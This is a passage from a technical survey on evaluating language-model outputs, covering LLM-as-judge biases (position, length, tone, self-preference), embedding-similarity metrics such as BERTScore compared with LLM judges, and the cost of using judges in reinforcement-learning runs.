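Without a reference, GPT-4o graded little better than chance on questions it could not answer. A human reference raised its kappa from 0.16 to 0.81, a difference well beyond the stated margins of about 0.14. Using its own answer as the reference did not help, because that answer was wrong on these questions. A human reference gave the highest kappa in every row. Kappas from different rows can't be safely compared because the rows contain different mixes of correct and incorrect responses, so the 0.81 doesn't show that GPT-4o graded better where it knew less.

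LLM judges need a correct reference answer, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together reached a kappa of 0.69 when given human references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and little different, at 0.50, with an unrelated answer from another question. Subtly wrong references reduced it to 0.21, mainly because the judges rejected correct responses. In a few cases, a judge identified the reference as wrong and still graded the response correctly.

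Benchmarks can contain wrong reference answers. GPT-4 wrote the 40 reference answers that MT-Bench supplied for its maths and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of them reached a wrong answer or used invalid reasoning. They recommend that people at least verify model-written references, which takes less work than writing new ones.

The judges in that study date from 2024. Newer models can answer many more questions, which probably explains much of the improvement on JudgeBench from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6. But the same difficulty returns whenever a developer tests a model that is as capable as the judge, on questions that neither can reliably answer. Some methods use a small set of human labels to correct a large number of judge verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, such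 methods can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

### Expert domains

In expert subjects, the judge is more likely not to know the answer, and a general reader is less likely to notice. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, question whether LLM judges are valid for tasks that require specialist knowledge. They compared GPT-4 with professionals in dietetics and mental health, and Krumdick and colleagues describe the agreement on 25 questions as only moderate. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) used the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. The grades a language model gave to other models' answers differed substantially from the examining committee's.

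An official answer helps here too, but it doesn't settle every case. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the correct answers when it graded 330 responses as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Its agreement with a human annotator was 68.7% by a strict count and 83.9% by a looser one that also credited incomplete answers. Deciding how much an answer may leave out takes standards as well as knowledge, and a reference answer alone doesn't specify those standards. The strict judge in *Beyond Case Law* had the same difficulty with underspecified legal answers. In such cases, stating in the prompt which details an answer must contain would probably help more than using a more knowledgeable judge.

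### Position bias

In pairwise comparison, a judge may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. The usual test is to ask for a verdict twice, with the answers in opposite orders. One measure of this bias is the share of pairs on which the preferred answer changes. Another is the difference between one half and the first position's share of wins across all comparisons. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report a difference of 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

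Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal this bias, because a judge that always favours the first position gives the same verdict whenever the order stays the same. By the study's reliability measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave the same verdict on more than 95% of repetitions.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two from 2024. For the 2026 judges, swapping the two answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than resending the same prompt did, compared with 37 more for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 more for GPT-4o.

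Other tests find much larger effects. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset of long answers, picking the same position after the answers were swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a small bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench, but when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries, 908 of its verdicts depended on order. Of those, 794 favoured the second summary and only one favoured the first. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 order-dependent verdicts on the same data. A judge can therefore show little position bias on one benchmark and much more on another task.

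Some of this variation probably comes from how close the two answers are in quality. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Across most of their bias tests, an irrelevant change reversed 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A policy's answers to the same prompt are often similar in quality, so a benchmark that pairs a strong model with a weak one may understate position bias in training.

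Extended reasoning reduces position bias but doesn't reliably remove it. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with a thinking mode, such as DeepSeek V3.2, showed almost no position bias in multiple-choice and multi-document tasks. As a judge on MT-Bench, however, DeepSeek V3.2 had a bias of 0.094. Norman and colleagues had predicted that three reasoning models would stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

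The standard correction is to query the judge in both orders and average the results, or to record a tie when the verdicts conflict, as Krumdick and colleagues did. This cancels a constant preference for one position but requires twice as many queries. The effect on accuracy can be modest. Averaging the two orders changed the accuracy of the typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

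A judge can also choose the same answer in both orders and be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges compared pairs of answers from JudgeBench. Verdicts that stayed the same in both orders were right only 60% to 69% of the time, and swapping the order would not have exposed the remaining errors. When the preferred answer changed with the order, the verdict in the original order was right 47% to 51% of the time. This is close to the expected half, because a judge that reverses its choice is right in exactly one of the two orders.

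Recording a tie can also discard a correct explanation from the judge. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a sound research design and a version with a planted flaw. Models often chose correctly in only one order, but their explanations in that order usually identified the flaw. Another model checked the explanations and judged that they did so in 92.0% of these cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. For tasks like this, it may be worth comparing the two explanations before recording a tie.

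### Length, tone and citations

Early LLM judges tended to prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This suggests that the preference has largely gone, but the measure doesn't control for quality. If longer answers in the test set were also better, a judge that penalised length could still show a correlation near zero.

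Lukassen and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of length by padding one answer in a pair and checking whether the verdict changes. In 500 pairs, they padded the better answer. All five judges from 2026 switched away from it often enough to meet the study's threshold for bias, which was at least 5 in 100 verdicts beyond chance, although the prompt told them to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. Earlier benchmarks padded only the worse answer, so a judge that penalises padding would have looked unbiased, or even unusually accurate.

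A statistical correction estimates how the verdict varies with the difference in length, then predicts what the verdict would be if the answers were equally long. This removes the average effect of length, but also some of the real difference in quality if longer answers are more complete. Developers also have to estimate the correction again for each judge, because one that subtracts credit for length, as GPT-3.5 Turbo would need, would add to the penalty that the 2026 judges already impose on longer answers.

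Tone and citations still affect the newest judges. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and separately added invented citations. The 2026 judges reacted to these changes at least as much as the 2024 ones. For a typical typed decision model, an emotional rewrite of the better answer reduced accuracy from 99% to 42%, and tone had a similar effect on LLM judges. The judges tended to reject answers with an added citation, whereas earlier work described a preference for such answers.

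Both results may overstate the bias. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the emotional versions, and it may have made the answers less clear as well as changing their tone. Clarity was one of the main differences between the better and worse answers in those pairs, so a changed verdict could have been justified. Some of the invented citations were implausible, so distrusting them may have been sensible. The study didn't have people judge the rewritten answers, so it is unclear how much of the effect was a mistake.

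### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers. The simplest test compares the scores it gives its own answers with those it gives other models' answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) ran this test on ten judges. GPT-5.5 scored its own outputs 0.86 points higher on average and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. These gaps could reflect bias, answer quality or both, and the study reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for other differences.

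*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known solutions and found that more capable models favoured their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were correct. It counts this self-preference as harmful only when the judge's own answer is wrong. Even that count can exaggerate the bias, according to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), because a judge is often uncertain on questions it got wrong and may choose badly regardless of who wrote the answers. The study therefore proposes measuring self-preference as how much more often a judge favours its own wrong answers than similarly wrong answers from another model of about the same ability.

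Other studies still find a bias after controlling for quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), several models answered medical questions and ranked all the answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them, so answer quality could not explain the difference. Removing the rubric did not weaken the bias. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

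The findings on self-preference conflict partly because the studies measure different things. A model that holds a mistaken belief about a drug may write it into an answer and later accept it as a judge, without recognising the answer as its own. This looks like self-preference when the model's grades are compared with those of outside judges, but it is also the error Krumdick and colleagues describe, where a judge misses mistakes it would have made itself. Their judges accepted wrong answers more often when grading their own responses, and the gap was largest with no reference or with the judge's own answer as the reference. A human reference narrowed the gap. Ho and colleagues, whose judges always saw the correct answer and the passage, found no self-preference. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6 Sol credited its own responses with complete answers 2.0 points more often than people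 did, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 points for the other three models, a difference too small to interpret.

Another explanation is that judges favour familiar text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text word by word, so it is low for text that resembles what the model would write. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier work that connects self-preference to low perplexity and finds biased evaluations where the judge model assigns a text high probability. On this account, a judge's rating depends partly on how predictable the wording is to that judge, which favours its own answers because they are the most predictable.

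*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether familiarity explains self-preference by comparing a judge's own outputs with other outputs of similar perplexity. If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio used to measure self-preference should have fallen to 1. Among the most predictable outputs, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and 1.03 on HealthBench, which covers medical conversations. Familiarity could explain nearly all of the bias on HealthBench, but not on LiveCodeBench. The ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own, which may be why hiding names does so little to reduce the bias.

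Using a different model as the judge avoids self-grading, but a judge from the same family as the model being graded may still be biased towards it. *Who Judges Matters* cites studies that found judges favouring other models from their own family, even after adjusting for quality. It is safer to use a judge from another developer, together with a verified reference for any question that has a correct answer.

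## Embedding similarity compared with LLM judges

A developer who has a verified reference answer can also measure each answer's embedding similarity to it instead of using an LLM judge. This costs less, but in most studies that test both methods on the same human ratings, a capable LLM judge's scores match those ratings more closely. Embedding similarity depends heavily on shared wording, so it tends to overrate wrong answers that resemble the reference and underrate correct ones that don't. It can outperform a weak judge or one that isn't given the reference, and it is useful for finding near-duplicates and measuring variety.

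### Comparing whole texts and comparing words

An encoder embeds text by computing a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) and then combining the vectors, often by averaging. One wrong word in a long answer may therefore hardly change the embedding.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed comparing the tokens directly. For each token in one text, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the other, and it averages these cosines in both directions:

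R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here xᵢ and yⱼ are the token vectors of the reference and the answer, and |x| and |y| are their token counts. Recall (R) is low if the answer leaves out much of the reference, and precision (P) is low if the answer contains much that the reference doesn't. F1 combines the two and is usually the final score.

Embedding similarity can score a wrong answer above a correct one, as an example with invented cosines shows. Suppose the reference is "The capital of France is Paris" and the answer is just "Paris". The answer's one word has a cosine of 0.9 with "Paris" in the reference, 0.7 with "France", 0.6 with "capital" and 0.4 with each of the other three words. Precision is 0.9, but recall is only (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 3 × 0.4) / 6 = 0.57, so F1 is 0.70. The wrong answer "The capital of France is Lyon" scores higher.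 If its five shared words match at 0.95 and "Lyon" matches "Paris" at 0.8, then precision, recall and F1 are all (5 × 0.95 + 0.8) / 6 = 0.925.

BERTScore can give rare words more weight. A token's weight is the negative log of the share of reference sentences in the test set that contain it, so "Paris" would normally count for more than "the". If "Paris" counts three times as much as each other word, the recall of the Lyon answer falls from 0.925 to 0.89. The fall is small because the vectors for "Lyon" and "Paris" are themselves similar.

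MoverScore also compares parts of the two texts. BERTScore lets several words match the same word, as all six reference words matched "Paris" above. MoverScore instead matches the whole of one text with the whole of the other, in the way that gives the smallest total distance, so a single word can't match every word in the other text.

Token matching does help with synonyms. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues give an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars" and BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although the second is closer in meaning. They tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems and found that it matched human judgments better than earlier scores did. Good results on translation may not carry over to open-ended questions, because answers to those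 can vary much more than translations, which have to stay fairly close to the source and therefore often to the reference.

### Why unrelated texts can score high

Two texts with nothing in common can have a high cosine similarity if the encoder adds nearly the same component to every vector. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0. If the encoder sets the third entry to 3 for every text, they become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), and their cosine rises to 9/10 = 0.9, even though the third entry contains no information about either text.

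Some real encoders behave much like this. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) measured the average cosine of random sentence pairs in four Turkish encoders that had not been trained to produce sentence embeddings. The averages ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, which is another reason a raw cosine has no fixed meaning.

The usual remedy is to rescale scores against a measured baseline. For each language and encoder, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues averaged the BERTScores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline, b, and rescaled each score to (score − b) / (1 − b). If b is 0.85, a raw score of 0.925 becomes 0.5. Like Tacheny's curves, this rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so the Lyon answer still scores higher than the correct one.

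Replacing cosine with another similarity measure can change how embeddings rank texts by closeness. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 measures on 19 encoders and seven datasets. On the ten encoders that spread their variance fairly evenly across dimensions, the best alternative improved on cosine by an average of only 0.001 in Spearman correlation. The average improvement was 0.055 on the nine encoders that concentrated their variance in a few dimensions. A single measure achieved nearly all of that gain by ranking the entries of each vector and comparing the ranks, which prevents a few very large entries from dominating.

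When Parupudi removed the dominant directions from the concentrated encoders, cosine recovered most of what it had lost. This supports the explanation, although removing a direction also removes any useful information in it. Most encoders trained for similarity were in the evenly spread group, but E5-Mistral was not, so each encoder is worth checking. Parupudi tests whether any single dimension holds more than 1% of the total variance. If none does, cosine is about as good as any simple alternative, and its remaining errors come from the embeddings.

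### Negations and changed numbers

A negation can reverse a sentence's meaning by changing one or two words. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants, which says that funding "may be available". The encoder gave the negated sentence a higher cosine similarity to the original (0.98) than a version with only a harmless change of emphasis, "may very well be available" (0.96).

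*Sentence Smith* (2025) measured how often different edits mislead embedding models. Replacing a word with its antonym misled them in 31% of cases, negation in 29%, swapping who did what to whom in 21%, and substituting a more general word in only about 9%. *ALEE* (2026), which uses the same four kinds of edit to test embeddings in many languages, gives changing "penguin" to "bird" as an example of the last kind. The results also depend on the encoder. In *Sentence Smith*, sentence-t5-large did well on every kind of edit.

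Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a production system's check on rewritten instructions, which flags a rewrite if the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the old and new versions is below 0.60. The check flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that scored 0.9608 after changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness. A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because the altered instructions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, while 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993.

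The AUC for each kind of change is the probability that an altered instruction had a lower similarity than a faithful rewrite. The check needs this to be high, but every value was below 0.5:

| Change | AUC, first set | AUC, separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different number or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted condition | 0.480 | 0.467 |

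The two sets contained only five and ten faithful rewrites, so the exact values are uncertain, but changed numbers were clearly harder to detect than negations. Difficulty detecting changed numbers is a serious weakness in a measure of answer quality, because a wrong dose or date can make an otherwise correct answer useless.

Word overlap explains much of this failure. Frias measured it as the number of tokens two texts share divided by the number of different tokens across both. Typical reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while rewrites in new words had about 0.06. Comparing these two groups with nine encoder configurations on two tasks gave an AUC of exactly 0 in 13 of 18 cases, meaning that in those cases every reversal had a higher cosine than every faithful rewrite.

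Embeddings can still contain some information about negation. When Frias balanced the word overlap, the AUC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, depending on the encoder and task. The two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 when distinguishing reversals from paraphrases with the same high overlap. Any test of negation therefore has to control for how much of the text changes. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) does this by comparing a one-token negation with a one-token insertion that doesn't change the meaning.

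In normal use, however, nobody balances the overlap. The best pass marks for high-overlap and low-overlap texts differed by a median of 0.26, so no single pass mark suited both. Frias also tested LlamaIndex's similarity evaluator at its default pass mark of 0.8. The evaluator accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder, and its Youden's J was at most 0.175.

Simple fixes also failed to generalize to new instructions. Frias trained a classifier on cosine similarity and word overlap, which scored 0.750 on the first set of instructions but 0.533 on a separately written set, where 0.5 is chance. A model trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another fell from 0.831 to 0.533. The tests were small, with 80 pairs in the balanced set and a single annotator, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it occurs.

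### Correct answers that look different

The opposite error is giving a low score to a correct answer because its length or wording differs from the reference's. In an extreme case, Hoche and colleagues found low cosine similarities between correct answers written as full sentences and bare references. Expanding those references into full sentences would probably raise the scores even if the answers stayed the same.

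BERTScore precision usually falls when an answer adds correct details that the reference doesn't mention, and recall falls when the answer omits something in the reference. Neither measures whether the added or missing words matter. Developers therefore have to choose references about as detailed as the answers they want, and a score may still change if they choose another valid reference. Oliva and colleagues cite a comparison of scores for medical notes in which the results varied with the reference text.

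The reference can also be wrong. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), a study of code-related tasks, found that many reference summaries in a widely used dataset were incorrect, so the researchers had to check the ones they used by hand. Embedding similarity gives higher scores to answers closer to the reference even when the reference is wrong, while an LLM judge sometimes detects the error.

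In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword 300 solutions to competition maths problems while keeping every step. The average cosine was 0.834 between the original and reworded versions, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same problem. The embedding therefore distinguished rewordings from different solutions on average. Wording still had a considerable influence, though the researchers describe its effect as marginal. If distance is 1 minus the cosine, rewording moved a solution 0.166 from the original on average, about half the 0.319 between different solutions.

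*IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of style by rewriting two teachers' comments more formally without changing their content. The similarity between the comments rose by 17% to 82% across five encoders, rose by 5% when GPT-4.1 judged it, and fell by 2% when Claude Sonnet 4 did. The experiment used only two comments, chosen for their low similarity, and even a small absolute change is a large percentage of a low score. It illustrates the effect of style but doesn't establish the average size of that effect.

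A standard similarity evaluator ignores the question, so it also can't account for which differences matter. Suppose an answer matches the Darwin reference except that it gives the year as 1860 instead of 1859. The answer gets the main point right if the question was "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", but it is wrong if the question was "When did the book come out?" The similarity score is the same in both cases, whereas a judge given the question can treat them differently.

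Embedding similarity can also give refusals fairly high scores. LlamaIndex's demonstration compares two responses with a long reference about why the sky looks blue. "The sky is typically blue" scores 0.875, and a refusal for lack of context scores 0.722. The default pass mark of 0.8 separates them, but the refusal falls only 0.078 short even though it contains no information about the sky.

### Measuring likeness

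Embeddings should match people's ratings of how similar two texts are better than their ratings of how good each text is, since embedding training is meant to capture similarity. IDEAlign tested the similarity case with experts in education.

Teachers and language models wrote comments on maths lessons and student essays. Other experts then read three comments on the same lesson or essay and picked the one whose content differed most from the other two. Ten maths educators made 640 choices, and seven English teachers made 458. Nam and colleagues tested 16 encoders against these choices, with and without a correction for dominant directions, along with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges. They asked the judges the same question as the experts, five times for each group of three comments.

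They measured agreement with the Hellinger distance, which compares two probability distributions and is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Lower values are better:

| Method | Maths lessons | Student essays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all three comments | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Ada embeddings | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| GPT-2 XL embeddings | 0.653 | 0.481 |
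| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.541 | 0.374 |

The embeddings look no better than guessing on the maths lessons, but the study's method of converting cosines into probabilities puts them at a disadvantage. The study sets the probability that A is the odd one out to the similarity of B and C, divided by the sum of all three similarities. Suppose B and C have a cosine of 0.90, and A has cosines of 0.80 and 0.82 with them. A is clearly the odd one out, but its probability is only 0.90 / 2.52 = 0.36. If the experts all chose A, the Hellinger distance would be √(1 − √0.36), or about 0.63. An encoder with cosines like these would therefore score about 0.63 even if it ranked the right comment first every time, close to the 0.65 it would score by giving all three comments equal probability.

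Comparing rankings avoids this problem. In an earlier preprint of the study, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2025) ranked pairs of comments by similarity and compared the rankings with the experts'. The LLM judges' rank correlations with the experts were 9% to 30% higher than those of embeddings and other traditional methods. This suggests that the judges' advantage is real, although the published distances probably exaggerate how badly the embeddings did.

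The judges still made many mistakes. In the published version, their rank correlations with the experts were between 0.59 and 0.68. GPT-4.1 chose the same maths comment as the majority of experts in 71% of the groups that experts found easy, but in only 44% of the hard ones, where guessing would match 33% of the time. Nam and colleagues recommend using such a judge to sort comments before human review, not to replace that review.

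Embeddings and judges agree more closely on whether two maths solutions take the same approach. Zhou and colleagues' training method, EVOL-RL, uses embeddings to encourage variety, so they tested whether a low cosine indicates a different approach or just different phrasing. For each of 60 competition problems, they took 64 solutions and sampled pairs from the most similar and least similar thirds by cosine. DeepSeek-V3.2, which was not given the cosines, then judged whether the two solutions in each pair used the same mathematical approach.

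The judge agreed with the cosine ranking on 83.9% of the pairs. It labelled 77.2% of the high-similarity pairs as the same approach and 90.6% of the low-similarity pairs as different. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the embedding rarely treats distinct solutions as similar, but by the judge's labels, nearly a quarter of the high-similarity pairs used different approaches. The test also left out the middle third of pairs, where disagreement is most likely, and had no human labels to check the judge against.

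The 83.9% figure doesn't measure which solution was better. Two solutions can use the same approach but differ in one arithmetic step that makes only one of them correct, and solutions that use different approaches can both be correct. An encoder could therefore group approaches perfectly and still be useless for grading. The check supports using embeddings to measure variety, but a developer who wants to score answers needs a comparison with quality ratings.

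### Measuring quality

*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* is one of the more detailed comparisons. Twelve small code models translated programs between languages, wrote functions from descriptions, and summarised code. Two people rated each of 450 responses from 1 to 5, and the study compared their average ratings with several automatic scores. BERTScore and MoverScore used UniXcoder, an encoder trained on code and text. ROUGE-L and METEOR mainly measure shared words. The table gives Spearman correlations, with 150 responses per task.

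| Scorer | Saw the reference? | Translation | Code generation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| MoverScore | Yes | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| ROUGE-L | Yes | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| METEOR | Yes | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | No | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | No | 0.33 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One person against the other | Yes | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

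The two larger judges were far better than the embedding scores on translation and somewhat better on code generation. MoverScore was slightly ahead of both judges on summaries. But with 150 responses, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.15, so MoverScore's lead over GPT-4o is not reliable. The small judge, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, was much worse than the embedding scores on both code generation and summaries.

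The similarity scores were calculated using the reference, and the human raters saw it too, but the judges didn't. This could explain part of the judges' poor results on summaries, since people may have penalised a summary for leaving out something the reference mentioned. A fairer comparison than the one in the table would give the judges the reference too. Simple word overlap also beat embeddings on two of the three tasks. A developer considering embeddings should test word overlap as well, because it takes even less compute.

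Studies of question answering mostly favour judges. *CUS-QA* (2025) collected human judgments of answers to open-ended questions about local knowledge, including some about images. Across individual answers, scores from Llama 3.3 70B as a judge had correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 with the human judgments, and the other automatic scores consistently did worse. BERTScore generally did worse than simple word overlap. When the study compared whole systems on the image questions, some of BERTScore's correlations were negative.

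*MobQA* (2025), which asks about people's movements over days and weeks, found modest positive correlations for BERTScore and BLEU and substantially higher ones for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini judges. *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026), which used Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, similarly found that no traditional score came close to the LLM judges overall on statistics problems. But BERTScore did correlate with human ratings of correctness for some models' answers, including those of DeepSeek and Llama.

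In legal answers, exact wording may be a sign of quality. *BenGER* (2026) compared automatic scores with blind human grades of 45 solutions to German legal problems. Sentence embeddings had a Pearson correlation of 0.32 with the grades, compared with 0.70 for BLEU and 0.72 for METEOR. All the embedding methods except MoverScore had weak correlations. With 45 solutions, the 95% intervals are about 0.03 to 0.56 for the sentence embeddings and 0.51 to 0.82 for BLEU, so the ranking is likely but not certain.

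A good legal answer has to use particular terms and cite particular rules. BLEU can match these, but a sentence embedding may not distinguish them from similar ones. The graders also worked from the same reference solution, so some correlation between their grades and word overlap was to be expected. Longer solutions tended to have more overlap and better grades, but overlap and grades were still associated after the study controlled for length. The LLM judge in *BenGER* gave less credit than the human graders to answers that shared many words with the reference.

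In *Evaluating RAG-based QA Systems*, Miyaji, Moulin and colleagues compared two systems that answer a consulting company's questions from its internal documents. The company's experts wrote 50 questions in Portuguese with reference answers and rated the systems' responses. The judge was Prometheus 2, an open model trained to evaluate other models. Its scores for single answers had a Pearson correlation of only 0.254 with the experts' ratings, but it agreed with the experts 80% of the time when choosing between two answers.

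The study doesn't report how well BERTScore correlated with the experts on individual answers. It does give average scores, and these favour BERTScore in one respect:

| Average score | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Prometheus 2 (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.709 |
| BLEU | 0.073 | 0.108 |

BERTScore ranked the two systems in the same order as the experts, while the judge gave them nearly equal scores, with the system the experts ranked lower slightly ahead. But with only two systems, a random score would also get the order right half the time, and BLEU got it right too. Even unrelated texts can have a high BERTScore, so Miyaji and colleagues are wrong to take its much higher values as evidence that it captures meaning better than BLEU. It is also unclear how many answers the results are based on, because several reported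 percentages, such as 66.7% agreement, can't come from exactly 50 or 100 ratings.

### When to use each score

A capable LLM judge with a verified reference is a better choice than embedding similarity when one word, number or negation can make an answer wrong, or when correct answers can look very different from each other. This covers most factual questions and explanations. The judge should also see the question, and its prompt can specify which differences to ignore, which isn't possible with plain cosine similarity. The judge still has biases, so its agreement with people needs to be tested on the task.

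Embeddings are better when the developer wants to measure likeness across many pairs, such as when finding near-duplicate answers or measuring how varied a policy's answers are. hamel.dev's *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025), a practitioner's guide, advises against using similarity scores to evaluate most applications but recommends them for searching documents and measuring diversity. LLM judges can make these comparisons too, but they need a separate query for every pair, while an encoder processes each text only once.

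Similarity can also measure quality well enough when acceptable answers stay close to the reference, as in some translation tasks, or when the only affordable judge is too weak for the subject. In those cases it makes sense to compare embeddings, word overlap and the judge on the same labelled answers. The test set should include correct answers worded differently from the reference and wrong answers that differ from it only in a number or a negation. Frias examined the test suites of four similarity components in common software and found that none included a pair of texts with similar wording but opposite meanings.

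## Choosing the size of the judge

Evaluating a finished model may take a thousand judge calls. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the policy samples, so even a short run takes tens of thousands of calls, and training usually pauses until they finish. A larger judge costs more and takes longer, and how much accuracy it adds depends heavily on the task.

### The cost of a training run

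The number of judge calls is a simple product:

calls = prompts per step × answers per prompt × steps × calls per answer

A small GRPO run might use 32 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt and 300 steps, or 32 × 8 × 300 = 76,800 answers. Suppose the judge grades each answer in one call, reading 1,000 tokens (instructions, question, reference and answer) and writing 200. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so one call costs 1,000 × $4/1,000,000 + 200 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.008. Two small models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, each cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40.

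| Judge | One call | One call per answer | Ten criteria, judged separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.016 | $1,229 | $12,288 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.008 | $614 | $6,144 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0002 | $15 | $154 |

The last column assumes a rubric of ten criteria, each judged in a separate call. Those calls share most of their input, and Anthropic charges 5% of the normal price when Opus 5.5 rereads stored input. If nearly all the input is shared, this cuts the $6,144 by about two fifths. Asking for all ten verdicts in one call would save more, but the verdict on one criterion could then influence the next.

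Longer reasoning and pairwise comparisons can also raise the cost. If Opus 5.5 reasons for 2,000 tokens instead of writing 200, the run with one call per answer costs $3,379 instead of $614. Comparing all 28 pairs in each group of eight, in both orders, takes seven calls per answer and costs at least $4,300.

An encoder of 150 to 600 million parameters processes each answer once and generates no text. A pass through a network takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a 500-token answer needs 0.15 to 0.6 trillion operations. A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 100 trillion operations a second could embed all 76,800 answers in two to eight minutes. A judge with 8 billion parameters needs 32 to 128 times as many operations for its 1,200 tokens, and it generates its output one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently. The price-comparison site modelcompare.dev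 lists OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a hosted encoder, at $0.02 per million tokens (*Pricing*, 2026), or about 77 cents for the whole run. That is a twentieth of the price of the small judge, but the difference is less than $15, so price is a poor reason to prefer embedding similarity to a small judge for a run of this size.

Time may be a better reason. Anthropic halves its prices for batch requests that it can process later, and OpenAI takes 30% off if the customer accepts a wait of up to two hours and 40% off for up to eight hours. If each of the 300 steps waited the full two hours, the run would take 25 days longer. These discounts are much better suited to evaluating a finished model than to a training loop.

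Rate limits can also slow training. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a hosted judge that could process 200 requests a minute. At that rate, the 256 calls in each step of the example take 77 seconds, which adds up to 6.4 hours over the run, or 64 hours with ten calls per answer. The GPUs that train the policy may be idle during that time, and the table doesn't include their cost.

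### Agreement with people by size

The 54 judges that Han and colleagues tested ranged from 1 billion (1B) to 405 billion parameters, and each saw a reference answer. Three model families show how kappa with people changes with size:

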